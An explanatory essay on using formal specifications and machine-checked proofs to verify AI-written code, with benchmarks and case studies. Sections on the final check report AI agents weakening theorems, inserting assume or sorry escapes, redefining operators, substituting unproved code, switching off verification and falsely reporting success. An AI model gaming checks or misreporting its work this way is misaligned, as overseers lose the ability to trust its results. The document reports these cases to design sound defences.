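# Formal specifications as human-checkable contracts for AI-generated code

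## What a formal specification is and what a verifier checks

A formal specification is a precise, machine-readable statement of what a program must do, not how it does it. A specification for a sorting program might require that the output contain the same items as the input and that no item be larger than the one after it, while allowing any sorting method. A verifier is a program that checks a proof that code meets its specification. If the verifier accepts the proof, the code meets the specification on every input the specification allows, including inputs nobody thought to test.

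Verifiers have existed for decades, but few programmers used them because a person had to write the proof. Kleppmann's blog post *Prediction* (2025) gives the example of seL4, a small operating-system kernel whose 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof to verify. AI systems can now write proofs of this kind, often together with the code, so the human effort required has started to fall.

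The need for formal verification has also grown. Ammann (2026), introducing a research programme at the British funding agency ARIA, writes that an AI agent now produces more software in an hour than a human team once wrote in months. Nobody can read code that fast, and the code is harder to review. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, points out that a language model's code looks right, compiles and often passes a few tests whether or not it is correct, which makes its bugs harder to spot than those in hand-written code. Review works best when the reviewer understands the problem at least as well as the author, which may not be the case when a person checks the work of a more able programmer. Even capable reviewers miss bugs. De Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, cites Heartbleed, a security hole in the OpenSSL encryption library that survived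 two years of code review.

Under this proposal, the reviewer judges whether a formal specification states what they want, rather than whether the code is right, and a machine checks whether the code meets the specification. Lahiri gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]. The user might want to keep one copy of each number, which gives [1, 2, 3, 4], or drop every number that occurs more than once, which gives [1, 3, 4]. A model that guesses wrong produces tidy code in which a reviewer would find no fault. A specification with the line "every number in the result occurs exactly once in the input" rules out [1, 2, 3, 4], and a user can accept or reject that line without looking at any code. The user still has to judge whether the line matches their intent, and can get it wrong.

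### The largest element of an array

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. This method, a piece of code that other code can call, returns the largest number in an array of integers.

```dafny
method Largest(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures exists k :: 0 <= k < a.Length && a[k] == m
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> a[k] <= m
{
  m := a[0];
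  var i := 1;
  while i < a.Length
    invariant 1 <= i <= a.Length
    invariant exists k :: 0 <= k < i && a[k] == m
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] <= m
  {
    if a[i] > m { m := a[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` and `ensures` lines are the method's contract, or specification. The `requires` line is the precondition, which must be true of the input before the method runs. Here the array must have at least one element, since an empty array has no largest one. The `ensures` lines form the postcondition, which must be true of the result. The `exists` line means that `m` is in the array, at some position `k`. Positions count from zero, so `a[0]` is the first element. The `forall` line means that `m` is an upper bound, so `a[k]` is at most `m` for every position `k` in the array. The arrow `==>` means "implies".

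The contract needs both `ensures` lines. Given [5, 3, 7], the number 1000 is an upper bound and the number 3 is a member, and neither is the largest element. A University of Utah lecture file contains a maximum method whose contract has only the upper-bound condition. The code there does compute the maximum, but the contract would equally allow a method that returned 1000. With both conditions in place only 7 remains, and the same holds for any array. Debian's *maximum.dfy*, an example file from the Dafny distribution, includes a lemma to this effect for lists: any two values that meet both conditions are equal. Each value is in the list, so neither can exceed the other. Dafny proves the lemma with no help. (The comment at the top of the file calls the two conditions "preconditions". They are postconditions, but no verifier checks comments.)

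The reader also has to know that a Dafny method with no `modifies` line is not allowed to change the array. If it were, it might overwrite every element with zero, return zero, and satisfy both `ensures` lines.

The code keeps the largest value so far in `m` and the next position to look at in `i`. On [5, 3, 7] it runs like this:

| Moment | `i` | `m` | Elements examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 1 | 5 | 5 |
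| After comparing 3 with 5 | 2 | 5 | 5, 3 |
| After comparing 7 with 5 | 3 | 7 | 5, 3, 7 |

At that point `i` equals the length of the array, the loop stops, and the method returns 7.

A run covers only one array, but a proof has to cover arrays of every length, so it can't trace the loop pass by pass. It relies instead on the loop invariants stated in the `invariant` lines. A loop invariant is a condition that holds when the program first reaches the loop and after every pass. In each row of the table, for example, `m` is one of the elements examined so far, and none of them exceeds it.

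Dafny first proves that the invariants hold on entry to the loop, when the program has examined one element and `m` equals it. This step needs the precondition, because without it `a[0]` might not exist. Dafny then proves that if the invariants hold before a pass through the loop, they hold after it. By induction, they hold after any number of passes. When the loop ends, `i < a.Length` is false, which together with the invariant `i <= a.Length` means that `i` equals `a.Length`. Substituting `a.Length` for `i` in the other two invariants gives exactly the two `ensures` lines.

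What Dafny has established has the form

$$\forall x.\; P(x) \Rightarrow Q(x, f(x))$$

The formula means that for every input $x$, if the precondition $P$ holds of $x$, then the postcondition $Q$ holds of $x$ and the program's output $f(x)$. In the example, $x$ is the array, $P$ is "the length is above zero" and $Q$ combines the membership and upper-bound conditions. Programmers call this property functional correctness. A test suite checks the same implication for a finite list of inputs. Where $P(x)$ is false, the formula puts no condition on the output, so a contract with an overly strict precondition may guarantee little or nothing, which is easy to miss.

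Formal specifications are much older than AI-written code. The slides in Instituto Superior Técnico's *Software Specification* quote Alan Turing's 1949 advice that a programmer should "make a number of definite assertions", so that whoever checks the routine can take them one at a time. Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, counts Turing's paper as one of three that founded the field, with those of Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare. Floyd (1967), in *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, attached a proposition to each connection in a flowchart. He noticed that the programmer need only supply the ones at the entrances and one in each innermost loop, much as Dafny users do now, because a mechanical prover could work out the others. Hoare (1969), in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, introduced the rule for loop invariants and the notation P{Q}R, meaning that if P is true before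 program Q runs, R is true when Q finishes. Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, supplied the word "contract", using the example of a courier service. The client must pay and hand over a parcel under five kilos, and the courier must then deliver it within four hours. Under this model, a broken precondition is a bug in the calling code, and a broken postcondition is a bug in the routine. Meyer's language, Eiffel, could check contracts while a program ran. Dafny proves them beforehand, for all inputs, and Verus does the same for Rust programs. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura started at Microsoft Research in 2013, comes from a separate line of proof assistants that mathematicians also use.

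### Solver-based checking: Dafny and Verus

Dafny translates a method and its contract into Boogie, an intermediate language for verification, and from there into logical formulas called verification conditions. If all of the formulas are true, the code meets its contract. One of them, slightly simplified, covers the upper-bound invariant in the case where the loop has just found a larger element:

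$$\big(\forall k.\; 0 \le k < i \Rightarrow a[k] \le m\big) \wedge a[i] > m \;\Rightarrow\; \forall k.\; 0 \le k < i+1 \Rightarrow a[k] \le a[i]$$

This formula is true because every earlier element is at most $m$, which is below $a[i]$, and $a[i]$ is at most itself. Dafny passes such formulas to Z3, an SMT solver, which is a program that decides whether any values satisfy a set of constraints over data such as integers and arrays. Z3 in effect looks for values that make the formula false. If it shows that none exist, the formula holds for all values.

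Verus works the same way, also with Z3. The chapter *SMT solving and automation* in its guide explains that no algorithm can prove every true formula, so verification sometimes fails on correct code. Loops are a common cause, because Z3 can't in general find invariants. A post on the Dafny blog gives the example of a method that finds the integer square root `r` of `N` by counting upwards until `(r+1)*(r+1)` exceeds `N`. The postcondition is `r*r <= N < (r+1)*(r+1)`. The right-hand inequality follows from the loop having stopped, but Dafny can't establish without an invariant that `r*r <= N` held throughout the loop, so it rejects the method. Adding `r*r <= N` as an invariant fixes this.

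Writing such hints used to be a specialist's job. The tool in that blog post, dafny-annotator, uses a language model to suggest them, tries each suggestion everywhere it could go in the program, and keeps one that Dafny can prove. A bad suggestion only wastes computing time.

Solver-based verifiers also check a method call using only the method's contract, not its body. The official Dafny guide demonstrates this with a method `Abs` that computes an absolute value under the contract `ensures 0 <= y`. Another method calls `Abs(3)` and asserts that the answer is 3. Dafny cannot verify the assertion, although the code would return 3, because the contract guarantees only a nonnegative result. A method that always returned 0 would satisfy the same contract. The guide fixes this by strengthening the postcondition until only the absolute value satisfies it. A person who reads a contract and skips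 the code can likewise rely only on what the contract states.

### Core-based checking: Lean

Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant. A programmer writes the function as ordinary Lean code and then states its specification as a theorem about that function. For a function `largest` on lists of integers, the contract from the Dafny example becomes:

```lean
theorem largest_spec (a : List Int) (h : a ≠ []) :
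    largest a ∈ a ∧ ∀ x ∈ a, x ≤ largest a
```

The precondition that the list is not empty is now the hypothesis `h`. Membership and the upper bound come after the colon, joined by `∧` ("and").

Lean requires a proof that the code meets its specification, and a solver's verdict is not enough. Proof writers usually use tactics, which are commands such as "argue by induction on the list" or "simplify". Each tactic generates a piece of a proof term, a full record of the argument in a very small logical language. The finished term goes to the kernel, a core program that only checks proof terms, according to the Lean reference manual. If a bug in a tactic produces a bad term, the kernel will reject it. *What is the kernel?*, a guide for people who want to write their own checker, calls this design the de Bruijn criterion, under which users need to trust only the small program that checks the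 proof, however complicated the search for it was. De Moura puts the kernel at a few thousand lines, and slides from Lean (2026) list alternative kernels in Rust and in Lean itself, so users can check the same proof with several.

Dafny and Verus require more trust, since a bug in the translation or in Z3 could let a false claim through. But they require far less proof-writing, as the lemma with no proof text shows. De Moura, who created Lean and earlier co-wrote Z3, argues that push-button solvers suit AI badly because a bare pass or fail gives a model nothing to learn from, and because proofs that worked can break when the solver updates. The first objection seems a bit overstated, since Dafny does report which clause it could not prove. Still, a Lean user sees the remaining goal after every step, which is much more informative.

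### Who has to be trusted, and what a person reads

In both designs, the verifier takes the specification, the code and the proof and accepts or rejects them in the same way whether the author was an expert, an error-prone model or a saboteur. Kleppmann concludes that it doesn't matter if language models hallucinate, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes how a compiler researcher used an AI agent to produce a 7,800-line correctness proof for part of a compiler in about four days. The agent wrote a proof script, compiled it, read the errors and tried again, often overnight. The researcher wrote none of the proof code.

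This only works if whoever writes the proof can't change the statement being proved. The same researcher reports that models sometimes silently weaken a theorem to make it easier to prove. Verification languages also have escape hatches for unfinished work, such as `sorry` in Lean, which stands in for a missing proof, and `assume(false)` in Verus, after which anything is provable. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models write verified code, and therefore scanned each answer for such tricks as well as running the verifier. The Lean manual's chapter on validating proofs puts unreviewed AI proofs in the same class as malicious ones and recommends a tool called comparator. The user writes a file of theorem statements with the proofs left blank, and the AI returns a completed version. Comparator then checks that the statements and all the definitions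 they depend on are unchanged, that the kernels accept the proofs, and that the proofs add no assumptions beyond a permitted list.

There are three artifacts: specification, code and proof. *VERINA* (2025), a benchmark of 189 programming problems in Lean, makes writing each one a separate task. A person reads the specification, while the verifier processes all three. In Lean the three are easy to tell apart, because the code is a definition and the specification is the statement of a theorem, with the proof underneath. In Dafny and Verus, according to Bursuc and colleagues, the contract sits at the top and the proof is mixed in with the code. The invariants in `Largest` are part of the proof, so a reader who wants to know what the method does can skip them along with the rest of the body. They still need to read any definition the specification uses. If a contract contains `sorted`, for example,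 they need to look up what it means in that file.

De Moura describes how an AI agent rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original. The theorem is a few lines long. In the February 2026 version, it had a precondition that the data be smaller than 1,024³ bytes, a limit the AI had picked because it was enough to finish the proof. A reader would spot this limit at once. By the June slides, the theorem held for any size up to a maximum that the caller sets. A reader might take longer to notice that neither version requires the compressed data to be smaller than the original.

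## Human-written specifications with AI-written code and proofs

In the simplest arrangement, a person writes a fixed specification, and an AI system writes both the code and a proof that the code meets it. Bursuc and colleagues call this vericoding, in contrast to vibe coding, where a model writes code from a description in ordinary language, without any proof about the result.

### The repair loop

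One task in their benchmark asks for a function `add` that adds two binary numbers. Each number is a list of 0s and 1s with the lowest digit first, so [0, 1, 1] stands for 6. The task file defines `valid_bitstr`, which is true of lists that contain only 0s and 1s, and `str2int`, which converts a list to the number it stands for. The Lean specification is:

```lean
theorem add_spec (v1 v2 : List Int)
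    (h1 : valid_bitstr v1) (h2 : valid_bitstr v2) :
    valid_bitstr (add v1 v2) ∧
    str2int (add v1 v2) = str2int v1 + str2int v2 := by sorry
```

The specification requires that if both inputs are valid, the output is valid and represents their sum. It doesn't cover how to carry digits, so the model has to work that out. The file has the placeholder `sorry` where the body of `add` and the proof should go, and the model supplies both.

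A script inserts the model's text into the original file, searches it for known ways of bypassing the verifier, and runs the verifier. If the text fails either step, the script sends the error messages back to the model, which tries again and may rewrite the code, the proof or both. Bursuc and colleagues allowed five attempts on most tasks.

When Dafny can't prove a clause, its error message sometimes includes a concrete input that breaks the clause. But the model often has to work out for itself whether to fix the code or the proof, as Yu and Martins point out in *Diversifying to Verify* (2026).

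Repeated attempts help a lot. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) uses a loop in which the model sees its full previous attempt, the feedback on it, and running notes on what it learned from earlier ones. On 250 competition programming problems with Dafny specifications, a single answer from GPT-5.5 verified 11.6% of the time, and the loop reached 56.4% with up to 20 attempts per problem.

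Much of the work in these attempts goes into finding invariants. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, give the example of a function that reverses the digits of an integer. Its loop removes the last digit of `cur` and appends it to `res`. The specification defines the right answer through a recursive function, here shortened to `rev(x, acc)`. If `x` is 0 it returns `acc`, and otherwise it moves the last digit of `x` to the end of `acc` and calls itself. For the input 123, leaving aside overflow and negative numbers, the loop runs like this:

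| Moment | `cur` | `res` | `rev(cur, res)` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 123 | 0 | 321 |
| After one pass | 12 | 3 | 321 |
| After two passes | 1 | 32 | 321 |
| After three passes | 0 | 321 | 321 |

The invariant is that the last column never changes. When the loop stops, `cur` is 0, so `rev(cur, res)` equals `res`, and `res` must be the right answer. Claude Opus 5.5 found this invariant without seeing the benchmark's own proof. It took about two minutes and three submissions, and wrote about 150 lines of Lean.

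The model can also change the program to make the proof easier. Yu and Martins had a model write four versions of each of 73 programs, combining arrays or lists with loops or recursion, and try to verify them in Why3, a solver-based verifier similar to Dafny. Of the 292 versions, 96 verified at first and 154 after two rounds of repair. At least one version verified for 49 of the 73 programs, slightly more than the 44 for the best single style.

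A contract that doesn't mention speed allows a slow program. Breen and colleagues compiled the 127 easy and medium programs that had passed verification and ran them on the original competition tests. 38 passed, and the other 89 ran out of time or memory, partly because the Python code Dafny generates is slow. None gave a wrong answer.

### What the final check has to establish

A verifier checks code only against the specification and assumptions in the file it is given, so a model that can edit the file can cheat. In *VeruSAGE*, Yang, Neamtu and colleagues (2025) asked models to write Verus proofs for real systems software. Without a tool to detect cheating, Claude Sonnet 4 cheated on 14% of tasks, Sonnet 4.5 on 7% and GPT-5 on 2%. The models cheated by assuming the property they were supposed to prove, marking functions as exempt from checking, or changing the contract. When they could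 run a cheat checker on their own work, the rate fell below 1.5% for all of them. In most of the remaining cases, the model couldn't finish a proof and left an assumption in place of the missing part.

Banning one way of bypassing verification may not stop an agent from using another. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes an agent writing security software in SPARK, a verifiable subset of the Ada language. When the agent couldn't prove some conditions, it told the prover to assume them and reported success. A human reviewer noticed, and the instructions were changed to ban this, but the agent later switched off verification for many pieces of code.

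#### The statement is unchanged

AxDafny extracts every `requires` and `ensures` clause from the original file and checks that they all still appear in the model's version. It allows new clauses because the model may need helper methods with their own contracts. This test would miss an extra `requires` clause on the main method, which would narrow the inputs the guarantee covers, so the benchmark's rules also forbid any change to the supplied specification. A model could also leave the clauses alone and rewrite a definition they use, for instance by making `valid_bitstr` true of every list. AxDafny uses a second language model to check for such rewrites.

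It's safer never to accept the model's file or rely on its own report of success. Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Vero*, a benchmark of whole Lean repositories, transfer only the text between marked points into a fresh copy of the original, which discards any edits elsewhere. Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, freeze the file up to the end of the theorem statement and pass the finished proof to Lean's comparator.

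A specification can change meaning even if its text stays the same. In Lean, a program can declare what `≤` means for a given type. Ye and colleagues warn that an agent could declare a version of `≤` that is always true and give it priority over the standard one. Any specification that uses `≤` on that type would then be trivial to prove. Their grader uses fixed rules and a language model to search for such declarations.

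#### No step is skipped or assumed

AxDafny rejects `assume` and the annotations that tell Dafny to accept a lemma without proof or to skip a check. *TLA-Verus* (2026) gives an example in Verus where `assume(false)` is hidden inside a macro, a named shorthand that expands into other code. Verus then reports zero errors, although the proof assumes what it should prove.

Lean makes this easier to check, because it can list every axiom a theorem depends on, including those inherited from other theorems. `sorry`, which stands in for an unfinished proof, appears in the list as an axiom. Most acceptance checks allow only Lean's three standard axioms. Ye and colleagues rejected 368 results this way, most commonly because of `native_decide`, a tactic that runs compiled code instead of having the kernel check a proof. On a repository for Base58, a text encoding with 58 symbols, GPT-5.5 used it to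 confirm a fact about all 58. The fact is true, but accepting the proof would mean trusting the Lean compiler as well as the kernel.

#### The code that runs is the code in the proof

Dafny's `extern` annotation marks code written elsewhere, and Verus's `external_body` makes the verifier accept a function's contract without checking its body. Lean's `implemented_by` attribute substitutes one function for another when the program runs. While building their benchmark, Ye and colleagues found an agent using it on a shortest-path problem. The agent defined its function as the value that satisfies the specification, if one exists. Lean's logic permits this definition, although no computer can run it. The proof that it meets the specification is trivial. The agent then attached an ordinary shortest-path algorithm to run in its place.

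That algorithm matched the reference on all 20,440 graphs in a test, but nobody had proved anything about it. A stronger specification wouldn't have helped, because the fake function is correct by definition under any specification with a single right answer. The grader now rejects `implemented_by` wherever the agent writes code.

Some escape hatches are legitimate. For example, a program that interacts with hardware has to assume something about the hardware. The checker in *TLA-Verus* therefore rejects only assumptions that were not in the original task. *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (2026) grades Verus programs on a scale from fully proved programs to those where Verus accepts the contracts of most state-changing functions without proof. Verus may report no errors at either end of the scale, so a person also needs to see the list of assumptions.

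#### What happens without a locked contract

*An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (Fan, Tran and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models alter contracts when they are free to. VeriFast is a verifier for C and other languages that is particularly good at checking how programs use memory. The researchers described the intended behaviour of 303 C functions in three forms: ordinary language, a formal contract, and a formal contract with the extra details that a proof needs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o each tried to produce a verifiable version of every function from each form, which gave 2,727 outputs. At least two people compared each output with its input.

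They judged 87% of the contracts equivalent to the original, 5% stronger, 4% weaker and 3% different in some other way. The models also changed what the C code did in 9% of outputs, and more than half of those changes stopped it from compiling. VeriFast accepted 31.4% of the outputs.

Of the 116 weakened contracts, 114 came from the ordinary-language inputs, where the model had to write the formal contract itself. The two human judges also disagreed most often on these inputs, because the descriptions were ambiguous. When the input already had a formal contract, the models weakened it in 2 of 1,818 cases. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the prompts didn't push them very hard to succeed, so the results may be weak evidence about how an agent would behave when it tries for hours to finish a proof.

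Forbidding all edits would remove the problem, but Fan and colleagues object that some programs can't be verified without a stronger contract or a change to the code. For example, VeriFast also checks that a program doesn't leak memory, which requires the contract to record which memory the program allocated. If the person left this out, the model can't complete the proof. As a compromise, Yu and Martins let the model repair the contract until Why3 accepts it and it agrees with the worked examples. After that, the model can change only the code and the proof. Where a person wrote the contract, the equivalent is for the model to propose a change and the person to approve it.

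### How often it works

Bursuc and colleagues published the first large measurement in September 2025. Their benchmark has 12,504 specifications in three languages, many of them translated from one language to another. They ran nine models on about 6,900 of these and reported a task as solved if any of the nine solved it:

| Language | Solved by at least one model | Best single model | Solved by at least one model, on 172 shared tasks |
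|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82.2% | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 95.9% |
| Verus | 44.3% | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 77.9% |
| Lean | 26.8% | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 44.2% |

The last column covers problems that exist in all three languages, so the difference doesn't come only from which tasks each language received.

Bursuc and colleagues offer some explanations. Dafny's integers can be any size, while Verus verifies Rust code, whose integers can overflow, and has separate types for specifications and running code. Verus is also newer, so models have seen less of it. The Lean proofs that models had trained on were mostly about mathematics rather than programs. The models also saw the state of the proof only five times per task, whereas a person sees it after every step.

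Adding a natural-language description to the specification made no significant difference on the subset tested, and scores were slightly worse on average. This makes sense if the proof is the hard part, since the models could usually write a plausible program from the specification alone and a description doesn't help them find an invariant.

DafnyBench tests a narrower task and has a longer record of results. It contains 782 Dafny programs with their contracts, and the model only has to restore deleted invariants and assertions. The best result in June 2024 was 68%. Bursuc and colleagues reached 96% a little over a year later, but this figure again combines several models, and the best single model scored 89%. AxDafny, which runs Gemini 3.1 Pro in a loop, has since reached 92.7% as a single system, compared with 68.5% for the same model with one answer.

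#### Results from 2026

Progress has been fast since then, including in Lean. OpenAI's o3 found only 4.9% of the proofs in VERINA, the benchmark of 189 Lean problems, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026). In October 2026 Ganguly and colleagues proved or disproved the statements in all 189, using Claude Fable 5 without extra training. Their system lets an agent hand parts of a proof to other agents, which can do the same, and the hardest proofs across their benchmarks took more than 300 agents.

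The same month, Serbanuta and colleagues reported on VeriContest, a set of 1,007 competition problems in Rust with expert-reviewed Verus specifications. In the benchmark's original evaluation, GPT-5.5 wrote correct code 92% of the time but an acceptable Verus proof on the first attempt only 14% of the time. Serbanuta and colleagues translated the code and specifications into Lean, and Claude Opus 5.5 proved all 1,325 resulting theorems. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20.

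This result can't be credited to Lean, because Opus 5.5 could run Lean without limit and had up to 40 official submissions per theorem, while GPT-5.5 had a single try. Given the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs in Verus, Opus 5.5 failed on only one. The choice of model seems to matter much more than the choice of language. On a sample of ten theorems, Claude Haiku 4.5 proved nothing in 43 attempts, while its successor Haiku 5.5 succeeded in 48 out of 50. The 2025 ranking of the three languages probably reflected what models had practised and how many tries they got more than any lasting differences between the languages.

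The translation into Lean adds another step to trust. The experts reviewed the Verus specifications, but the proofs are about Lean versions produced by a conversion program or an agent. Serbanuta and colleagues could test 658 of the 1,007 Lean versions against the benchmark's own test cases. They relied mostly on an agent to review the rest, and about 140 had neither a test nor an individual review. The reviews found no errors.

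Ganguly and colleagues generated harder tests by translating Rust solutions into Lean, which brings in overflow, array bounds and other details of real code. Their system proved 52.7% of 2,000 statements, with a limit of 30 minutes each. Their generator deliberately writes some false statements, so a perfect score may not be possible.

#### Real software and whole repositories

The 849 proof tasks in VeruSAGE come from eight verified Rust projects, including operating systems, a memory allocator and storage software. Each task consists of one function and the definitions and contracts it depends on. The specification in a task averages 496 lines, compared with 8 in an earlier benchmark of small Verus programs. Sonnet 4.5, with a general coding agent and a short prompt, proved 81% of the tasks in an average of 7.2 minutes. An earlier system built specifically for Verus proofs proved 20%.

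Sonnet 4.5 scored lowest, at 37%, on a controller for Kubernetes, a system that manages large groups of computers. Many of those proofs need an inductive invariant for the whole system, a property that every possible step preserves. The property the person cares about often isn't preserved by itself, so the model has to find a stronger one that is.

Agents have the same difficulty with whole repositories. Vero contains 43 repositories with 2,705 specifications in total, and the agent has to write all the code and proofs within 90 minutes. The best agent, using GPT-5.5, proved 87.3% of the specifications but completed only 27 of the 43 repositories. Completion is the right measure because the code may violate any specification left unproved.

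One of the repositories models a piggy bank as a program on a blockchain. All eight test runs proved the same 17 of its 23 specifications and failed on the rest. Each of the 17 specifies a rule for a single operation, for example that only the owner can smash the bank. The other six make claims about every state the blockchain can reach, so proving them requires an inductive invariant. The models tested are all older than Opus 5.5, so the score of 27 is probably out of date.

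### What is left for the person

Even with a sound final check, somebody has to choose what to specify. Yang and colleagues point out that their models received programs that were already correct, with a full contract on every function. They found no evidence that models could break a goal for a whole system down into the right contracts for each part. In practice, developers adjust those contracts many times as they discover that one is too weak for its callers to use or too strong to prove.

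The person also has to judge what a failed proof attempt means. In one unfinished project, human experts had written ten lemmas that had no proofs yet. Sonnet 4.5 found that five of the statements needed changes, and the experts agreed. According to one lemma, if you remove the first element of a sequence, the rest doesn't contain that element. This is false for [1, 1], and the model found the error after Verus had rejected several proof attempts. The corrected lemma requires the sequence to have no duplicates.

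The loop is good at exposing mistakes of this kind because the model gets stuck trying to prove a false statement. It doesn't expose a specification that is too weak, because the model can prove it, often more easily than the right one, and every check passes. Bursuc and colleagues checked a sample of their solved tasks by hand and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations.

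Models can still benefit from human help with the proofs. Yang and colleagues tested Sonnet 4.5 on 17 functions for which experts had written partial proofs. It completed 16 when it started from the experts' work and 6 when it started from scratch.

Writing good specifications takes longer than proving them. For Vero, AI agents translated or drafted the specifications and people reviewed every stage. Each repository had 63 specifications on average and required about $60 of model use, plus several hours of human work for an easy repository or a few days for a hard one. Some errors survived the review, and the researchers found them because agents could submit a proof that no program could satisfy a specification. Breen and colleagues had a language model compare their 250 Dafny specifications with the original problem statements, and 14 needed correction.

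*Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, a 2025 account by a researcher at the verification company Galois, describes using Claude Code to express a published theory of concurrent programs in Lean. The researcher managed the project and wrote almost no Lean. Most mistakes were easy to fix because Lean reported them, but misunderstandings that produced no error took much longer. The agent would write a wrong idea into a comment and later rely on it, and untangling this took an expert so long that the project was probably slower than doing the work by hand. This may take less time with newer models. The researcher trusted the theorems that Lean had checked, but more than 60% of the Lean code consisted of definitions, and only a careful human audit could show that these matched the published theory.

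## How much shorter the specification is than the code

Reading a specification instead of code only saves effort if the specification is much shorter. For small programs it usually isn't. The contract of `Largest` takes three lines, the code takes five, and the loop invariants take another three. A reviewer who can read Dafny would check the code about as fast as the contract.

Proponents hope that the specification stays short while the program grows. In the most appealing case, de Moura's zlib example, a theorem of a few lines covers a whole compression library. Kleppmann prefers AI-written code with a proof to handwritten code "with all its artisanal bugs", and would not have people review the code. On this view, writing a specification still takes expertise and careful thought, but far less time than writing a proof by hand.

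A reviewer saves time by reading the specification instead of the code, so the relevant comparison is between those two. The AI-proved projects of 2026 have specifications that look tiny beside their enormous proofs, but that doesn't measure the reviewer's savings, because nobody was going to read the proofs. Published figures comparing specifications with code are much harder to find.

### The Signal proofs

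The developers of the encrypted messaging app Signal publish its encryption code as a library called libsignal. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents at Google DeepMind proved security properties of libsignal's compiled machine code. Researchers and AI models wrote the specifications in Lean, and people reviewed every one, according to the news report *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code*. Other agents then wrote the proofs. The system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel checked it against the approved specification.

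The verification of Signal's protocol took four weeks and produced about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust. That is about 250 lines of proof for each trusted line. The public announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), puts the proof at "over three million lines", which would still be more than 100 for each trusted line.

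In absolute terms, 26,000 lines is a lot to read. At fifty lines to a page, it would fill more than 500 pages, and it is about three times as long as the seL4 kernel's C code.

Part of that length isn't specific to Signal. Because the proofs are about machine code, the trusted lines include a model of what each instruction does on a 64-bit ARM processor. Another project could reuse this model for any program compiled for those processors, and would have much less new text to review.

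The rest is the security specification, whose properties are short when stated in English. Forward secrecy means that an attacker who steals a key today can't read yesterday's messages. Post-compromise security means that a conversation becomes safe again after an attacker has had temporary access to a device. Stating either one in Lean requires defining which messages an attacker can intercept or alter, which keys they can steal and when, and what counts as learning a message. The ten theorems themselves are probably a small part of the text.

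Proofs also differ in how they define the attacker. A symbolic proof assumes that nobody can break the encryption without the right key. A computational proof treats the attacker as a program with limited computing power and relies on assumptions about the underlying ciphers. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the Signal project used computational proofs to cover attackers with ordinary computers and a symbolic proof to cover the secrecy of the initial handshake against a future quantum computer.

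Even at this length, the specification covers only part of Signal. The agents verified a small command-line program, linked with libsignal, that sets up a session between two people and exchanges messages. The proof does not cover group chats, the phone apps, using one account on several devices, timing leaks or key generation. Leaving out key generation matters because the secrecy theorems don't help if the keys are easy to guess.

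The proofs revealed no new vulnerabilities in the parts they covered. This could mean that the code is good or that the specification is too weak to rule out bad code. To test the specification, the team put two old Signal bugs back into a copy of the program. In both cases, the agents produced a machine-checked proof that the buggy version violated one of the symbolic security theorems. Such a proof is better evidence than a failure to prove the theorem, since an agent can fail to prove a true statement. However, the test covered only two bugs, both of which the team already knew about.

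It is less clear how much of the text people studied. EconoTimes reports that the agents flagged roughly 1% of the codebase for closer human review. The other news report takes the figure as 1% of the proof, which would be about 65,000 lines, more than twice the length of the trusted text.

### A test as the specification

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company, avoided writing specifications for these proofs by taking each one from a test that the library already had.

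The tests were fuzz harnesses. Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of random inputs and watching for crashes, and Google's OSS-Fuzz service does this continuously for open-source projects. A fuzz harness is a short function that takes a string of bytes and passes it to the library. A fuzzer checks that the harness doesn't crash on the inputs it happens to try. The project, called OSS-Verify, replaced this with a theorem about every input below a size limit:

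$$\forall x.\; |x| < 64\,\text{MB} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the harness exits normally on } x$$

Here the size limit is the precondition and a normal exit is the postcondition.

*Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026), a critique of the project by researchers at the National University of Singapore, describes how it works. A script compiles the library and the harness into one program for RISC-V processors. The compiler adds checks that make the program crash on an invalid memory access, which might otherwise silently corrupt data, so "never crashes" includes memory safety. The script then generates the theorem from the program and a formal model of RISC-V and Linux, and a Claude agent proves it in Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean. If the agent finds a real bug, it patches the library, the script generates a new theorem for the patched program, and the agent proves that one.

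An agent that is allowed to edit the program can cheat by rewriting it to do nothing, so that it can't crash. To discourage this, the project penalised patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and logged every patch for audit.

The agents proved theorems for 239 harnesses and found hundreds of bugs while doing so. Some of these bugs appear only on inputs of tens of megabytes, which a fuzzer is unlikely to try. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries*), and Lim and colleagues put a typical proof at about 600,000 lines.

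A theorem that a harness never crashes can also prove properties of the code's output. Many harnesses check results themselves and crash if a check fails. For instance, a harness might check that compressing and then decompressing some data returns the original. Proving that this harness never crashes also proves that the round trip returns the original.

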